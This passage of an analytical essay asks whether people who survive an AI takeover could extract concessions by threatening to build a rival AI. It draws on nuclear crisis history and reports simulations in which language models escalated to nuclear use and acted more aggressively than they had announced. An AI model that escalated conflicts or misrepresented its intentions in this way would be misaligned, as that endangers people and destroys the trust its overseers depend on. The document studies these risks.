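A commenter replied that AIs which partly share human values might naturally form a coalition with people, and the remaining AIs might then form an opposing one, citing the alliances of the Second World War as examples. Survivors would have little reason to find this reassuring, because their rival AI would be unaligned by design and would more naturally join the opposing coalition.

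In another online debate, one participant argued that an AI faction could gain by telling people about other factions' plans, and that people's promises to reward it might be more credible because they are committed to upholding their legal institutions. That could help before a takeover, but afterwards the survivors would have hardly any institutions left and could offer a rival much less than the incumbent could.

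In the original tree, people had a 5% chance of living well because the two AIs held each other in check. If the AIs formed an alliance instead, that chance could disappear, and building the rival would be worth nothing to people. The incumbent would also lose less, since it would give up a share of its resources but avoid a war. If a settlement cost it 20% of its output instead of 50%, it would concede only to a risk above 10%, compared with 4% before. If the settlement cost 5%, the risk would have to exceed 40%, which is the most that people in the example would accept.

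But the incumbent would still have to give up something in an alliance. The essay notes that the AIs would have no reason to admit more parties to their agreement, because each newcomer would reduce everyone else's share. An incumbent that already had everything would have the same reason to prevent a rival from appearing. The danger to the incumbent would depend on how strong the rival became before the two met. A system that had just escaped from a makeshift data centre might accept a very small share.

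A rival that did want to fight might not do much damage. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three ways to respond to a hostile AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent against it. It found none of them reliable.

Governments would at least have designed those tools for the job, whereas survivors would be hoping that an AI with its own goals happened to attack the right target. The threat could still work if the rival had only a modest chance of success, because the incumbent would give up very little by conceding. If the concession were 2% of the incumbent's output and the rival could destroy half of that output, a 40% chance that people complete the rival would be enough, provided it then had more than a 10% chance of doing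 the damage.

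## What nuclear crises and simulations show

There has never been a real contest between people and a more capable AI, and nobody has threatened to build an unaligned rival to one. The closest evidence comes from nuclear crises, which had humans on both sides, and from simulations, in which nobody could be hurt.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy wanted the missiles gone, and his military chiefs recommended bombing them. On 22 October he instead announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is traditionally an act of war.

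The quarantine could keep more weapons from reaching Cuba, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, ordered most of the ships carrying them to turn back before they reached the line. But the quarantine could not remove the missiles already on the island, which Soviet crews kept working to make ready. Kennedy needed compellence to get those missiles out, and the pressure came from the growing dangers of an American attack on Cuba and of a war that neither leader had ordered.

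Kennedy controlled which ships the navy would stop, and Khrushchev controlled whether any would try to get through. On 27 October, however, subordinates on each side did things that neither leader had approved. Soviet air-defence officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. The same day, another U-2 got lost on an air-sampling flight near the North Pole and flew over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

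Schelling's rocking boat describes these incidents well, since they put both countries in danger without either leader choosing it. But Anderson's death did not lead straight to war. Although Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the United States should bomb any battery that shot down a U-2, Kennedy held off when one did. This fits Pauly and McDermott's picture of a cliff with ledges.

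Some of the gravest dangers of the Cuban missile crisis gave the Soviets no leverage, because American leaders didn't know about them at the time. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and Soviet troops on the island had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. Survivors whose half-trained AI was close to escaping would likewise gain no leverage from that risk unless the incumbent noticed it.

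On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He warned that time was short and offered a bargain. The United States would publicly promise not to invade Cuba. It would also withdraw its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey within four or five months, as long as the Soviet Union kept the withdrawal secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would remove the missiles from Cuba.

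Historians disagree about whether the risk of war or the bargain settled the crisis, partly because the danger peaked and the deal was made within a few hours of each other. People close to Kennedy left the deal over Turkey out of their early accounts and credited his firmness. When the deal became known, the outcome looked much more like an ordinary trade. But the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, working from Soviet records, concluded that Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw in return for the promise not to invade Cuba when he heard about the offer on Turkey. If they are right, he would have withdrawn without the offer to remove the Jupiter missiles, but he still received a concession that he could use to justify the retreat.

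Most plausibly, the risk made Kennedy and Khrushchev want to settle quickly, and the bargain let them. This is only partly encouraging for survivors. The shared danger pushed a powerful opponent to settle, but it also pushed the side applying the pressure, and Kennedy may have given up more than he needed to. The two leaders were also better placed than survivors would be to end the danger, because American planes could photograph the missiles on the decks of the Soviet ships taking them home. Survivors could not use photographs to prove that they had stopped training an AI.

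An incumbent that protects its reputation by refusing to give in to threats might still secretly give one valley what it wants, as in the Turkish deal. This would be harder to hide than Khrushchev's agreement about missiles in another country, because the valley's neighbours would see that its lights were on and expect an explanation.

### Whether nuclear threats usually work

In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies with seemingly opposite findings. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined whether states with nuclear weapons are better at forcing others to change their behaviour. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) examined whether the better-armed side tends to win when two nuclear states confront each other.

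| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 200 compellent threats, 1918–2001 | 52 nuclear crisis dyads (pairs of opposing states) |
| Comparison | Nuclear states with non-nuclear states | States with nuclear superiority with states without it |
| Outcome measured | Whether the target gave in to the threat | Whether the state won the crisis |
| Result | Nuclear states did no better | Superior states won more often |

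Both results can be true. Nuclear threats might work no better than threats backed by tanks, even if a state with many warheads does better than one with few in a nuclear crisis. The studies also count success differently. A state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, which is closer to deterrence than compellence.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation applies well to a rival AI. They argue that compellent threats work best when the threatener could seize the disputed thing by force, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, because they destroy the city a conqueror would want to use, and using them may bring ruin on their owner. Building a rival AI would not give survivors their power station either, and it would probably kill them.

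Kroenig starts from brinkmanship theory. He argues that nuclear superiority helps because a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will run more risk and can hold out for longer. He also found some support for the idea that the political stakes matter. In a post for the blog Duck of Minerva, he wrote that the advantage of superiority appears both in simple comparisons and in regressions that adjust for other differences between the states.

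On this reasoning, superiority would favour the incumbent, which might survive a rival that people would not. In the earlier example, a rival would destroy half the incumbent's output, and the incumbent conceded at any risk above 4%. If a rival would destroy everything, the incumbent would concede at any risk above 2%, so being able to survive the disaster doubles the risk it will run. But people who score standing down at 60 would still accept a risk of up to 40%, because the dispute matters much more to them.

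Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, call Kroenig's result "extremely unrobust". They found that it depends on how the cases are classified and which statistical model is used, and that the original study greatly understates its uncertainty. They emphasise an assured ability to strike back after an attack, rather than superiority. If they are right, survivors would gain more by protecting their hardware than by making the rival more destructive.

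Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, raised a different objection in a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF. Kroenig's argument partly relies on counting how many cities and people each side could destroy. Glaser thinks this does not overcome the older view that superiority matters little when both sides face devastation. If a state would lose its 50 largest cities, the fact that its enemy would lose 80 gives it little reason to be bold.

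Studies of nuclear crises reach conflicting results partly because there have been few serious crises, and they were not much alike. An essay from the Stimson Center argues that conclusions about brinkmanship depend on a few cases in which leaders took real risks, and that these do not include crises over places such as Angola and the Congo. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) similarly argues that if crises follow different logics, an average over all of them will depend on the cases and methods a researcher chooses.

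Even if everyone agreed on the averages, they would be hard to apply to survivors, who might have only the threat to bargain with. Nuclear states also had armies, trade and allies.

### The crises that are missing

The data may leave out threats that work without anyone making them openly. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) points out that states choose whether to enter a crisis and whether to leave it. Weak or less committed states often give way early, so the opponents that remain as a crisis escalates tend to be similar in strength and commitment.

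Suppose a nuclear state has 100 disputes. In 60 of them, the other side gives in without an open threat because it knows the state has nuclear weapons. The state makes open threats in the remaining 40, and 10 of those succeed. A researcher who counted only open threats would find a success rate of 25%, although the state got its way in 70 of the 100 disputes. Kroenig tried to correct for this kind of selection, but any correction depends on assumptions about disputes that never became crises.

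A poor record of open threats would therefore not prove that survivors had no bargaining power. An incumbent might treat them tolerably because it had already considered what they could do. But an incumbent that took their power station despite this unspoken danger has shown that it is harder than most to sway with threats.

No crisis between great powers has led to nuclear war, so people can study only crises that the world survived. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, calls this survivorship bias and notes that the historical record covers only about 80 years.

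If the world went through twenty serious nuclear crises, each with a 10% chance of all-out war, it would have about a 12% chance of getting through all of them safely. Its historians would then have the same peaceful record as if the risk had been zero. Twenty safe endings therefore cannot rule out a 10% risk per crisis with much confidence, even before accounting for the possibility that a war would leave no one to record it.

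According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If it was one in three, there was a two in three chance that war would be avoided and his decisions would look prudent afterwards.

The bias would be worse for threats to build a rival AI. Some historians would probably survive a nuclear war and record how it began, but nobody would be left to record a threat that ended with a rival AI killing everyone. Anyone looking back on earlier threats would therefore find that none had ended in extinction, however dangerous they had been.

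### Language models in simulated crises

Simulations can include disasters that have not happened. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

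Payne's experiment was longer and more detailed. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move and announced its intended action. Both models then acted at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their announcements. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

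At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. At least one side threatened an all-out strategic attack in 76%. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
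| Threat of a strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Threats seldom made an opponent back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions for which he could see the opponent's next move, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. After actions at the level of tactical nuclear use, the figure was 18%. The few successes involved models that had already shown they would act. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting line, which accounted for about 7% of actions.

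In one game, Gemini came very close to threatening mutual destruction. It was losing ground to GPT-5.2 as a deadline approached, and it threatened to launch everything at its opponent's cities unless GPT-5.2 stopped, adding that "we either win together or perish together". GPT-5.2 won both of its deadline games in that scenario.

An incumbent that behaved like these models would be a very bad target for brinkmanship. But the game's rules explain some of the result. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side with a large enough territorial lead won. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the models had nothing of their own to lose. The models also played only against one another, so the game cannot show whether people would have conceded more under the same rules. And a 25% rate of backing down means little unless we know how often opponents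 would have backed down anyway.

Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It was so restrained in the games without a deadline that its opponents began to ignore it. When it faced certain defeat by a fixed date, it escalated suddenly. Twice, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through just before GPT-5.2 struck. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

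The plain threat to build a rival fails because the incumbent correctly predicts that people will back down. Gemini's mistake shows how such a prediction can go wrong when it rests on past behaviour and the other side has since become desperate. Slantchev argues that a compellent threat also needs a deadline. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that as the deadline approached, an incumbent that expected to lose something it badly wanted might attack instead of giving in.

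Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into something more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level and an accident raised it to all-out war. Schelling thought a disaster could happen this way, without anyone choosing it, although here the randomness was programmed into the game.

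The models did not always treat accidents as a reason for caution. After an accident of its own, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now expect it to escalate unpredictably, and that it could use this to its advantage. Survivors might also be tempted to exploit an accident if a system escaped from their data centre and did no lasting harm. But the incumbent could not tell whether they had released it on purpose, and might conclude that it had to strike before another system got out.

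The experiment also bears on whether people could trust a concession. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record and still failed to adjust. If an incumbent behaved like this, years of honest dealing over small matters would give survivors little evidence about whether it would keep its word on a large one.

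Newer models quickly superseded these three, as Payne expected. He also warns that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings firmly. The results are best taken as examples of how an AI might reason about threats, not as estimates of how often an incumbent would give in, because an AI that had already taken over the world would have its own goals, while these models were playing roles Payne had written.

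### Exercises with people

Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. This supports the reasoning behind doomsday devices, at least when the target is human. An incumbent AI could examine the device itself, so it would be less likely to rely on a general impression of automatic systems.

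Some exercises have pitted people against an AI. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), human players defended NATO's Arctic territory against an AI playing Russia. The game had five turns covering about 24 hours, and the organisers deliberately gave both sides incomplete information. They wanted to know whether the AI behaved recognisably like Russia, so the game provides little evidence of how an AI would bargain for itself.

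RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had the more relevant opponent, an AI that nobody controlled. RAND ran four two-hour sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025. A total of 50 players took the roles of the president's top national security advisers. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

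In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

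In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

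An incumbent that detected a half-built rival would have a similar problem. It might want to make a deal with a disciplined group, attack a reckless one, and ignore a bluffing one. If it couldn't tell which group was responsible, it might choose a response that worked against all of them, most obviously disarming everyone. The incumbent would probably be much better than the players at tracing an attack, but the survivors would also be trying to hide.

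The exercise did not test whether threats work on an AI, because the rogue agents never communicated and the players had no demand to accept or refuse. The players asked for a better understanding of such an AI's motives and psychology so that they could try to talk to it. They also wanted ways to attack it, and their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Survivors would know which AI they were addressing, but they would need some of the same understanding to judge what the incumbent feared.

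In every session, some players argued that the country would need its own AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted plans to keep developing it during the crisis. They meant defensive systems under human control. But if survivors reasoned the same way, the incumbent might have to expect new AI projects whether or not anyone made a threat, and it would be harder to believe the survivors' assurance that a concession would end the danger.
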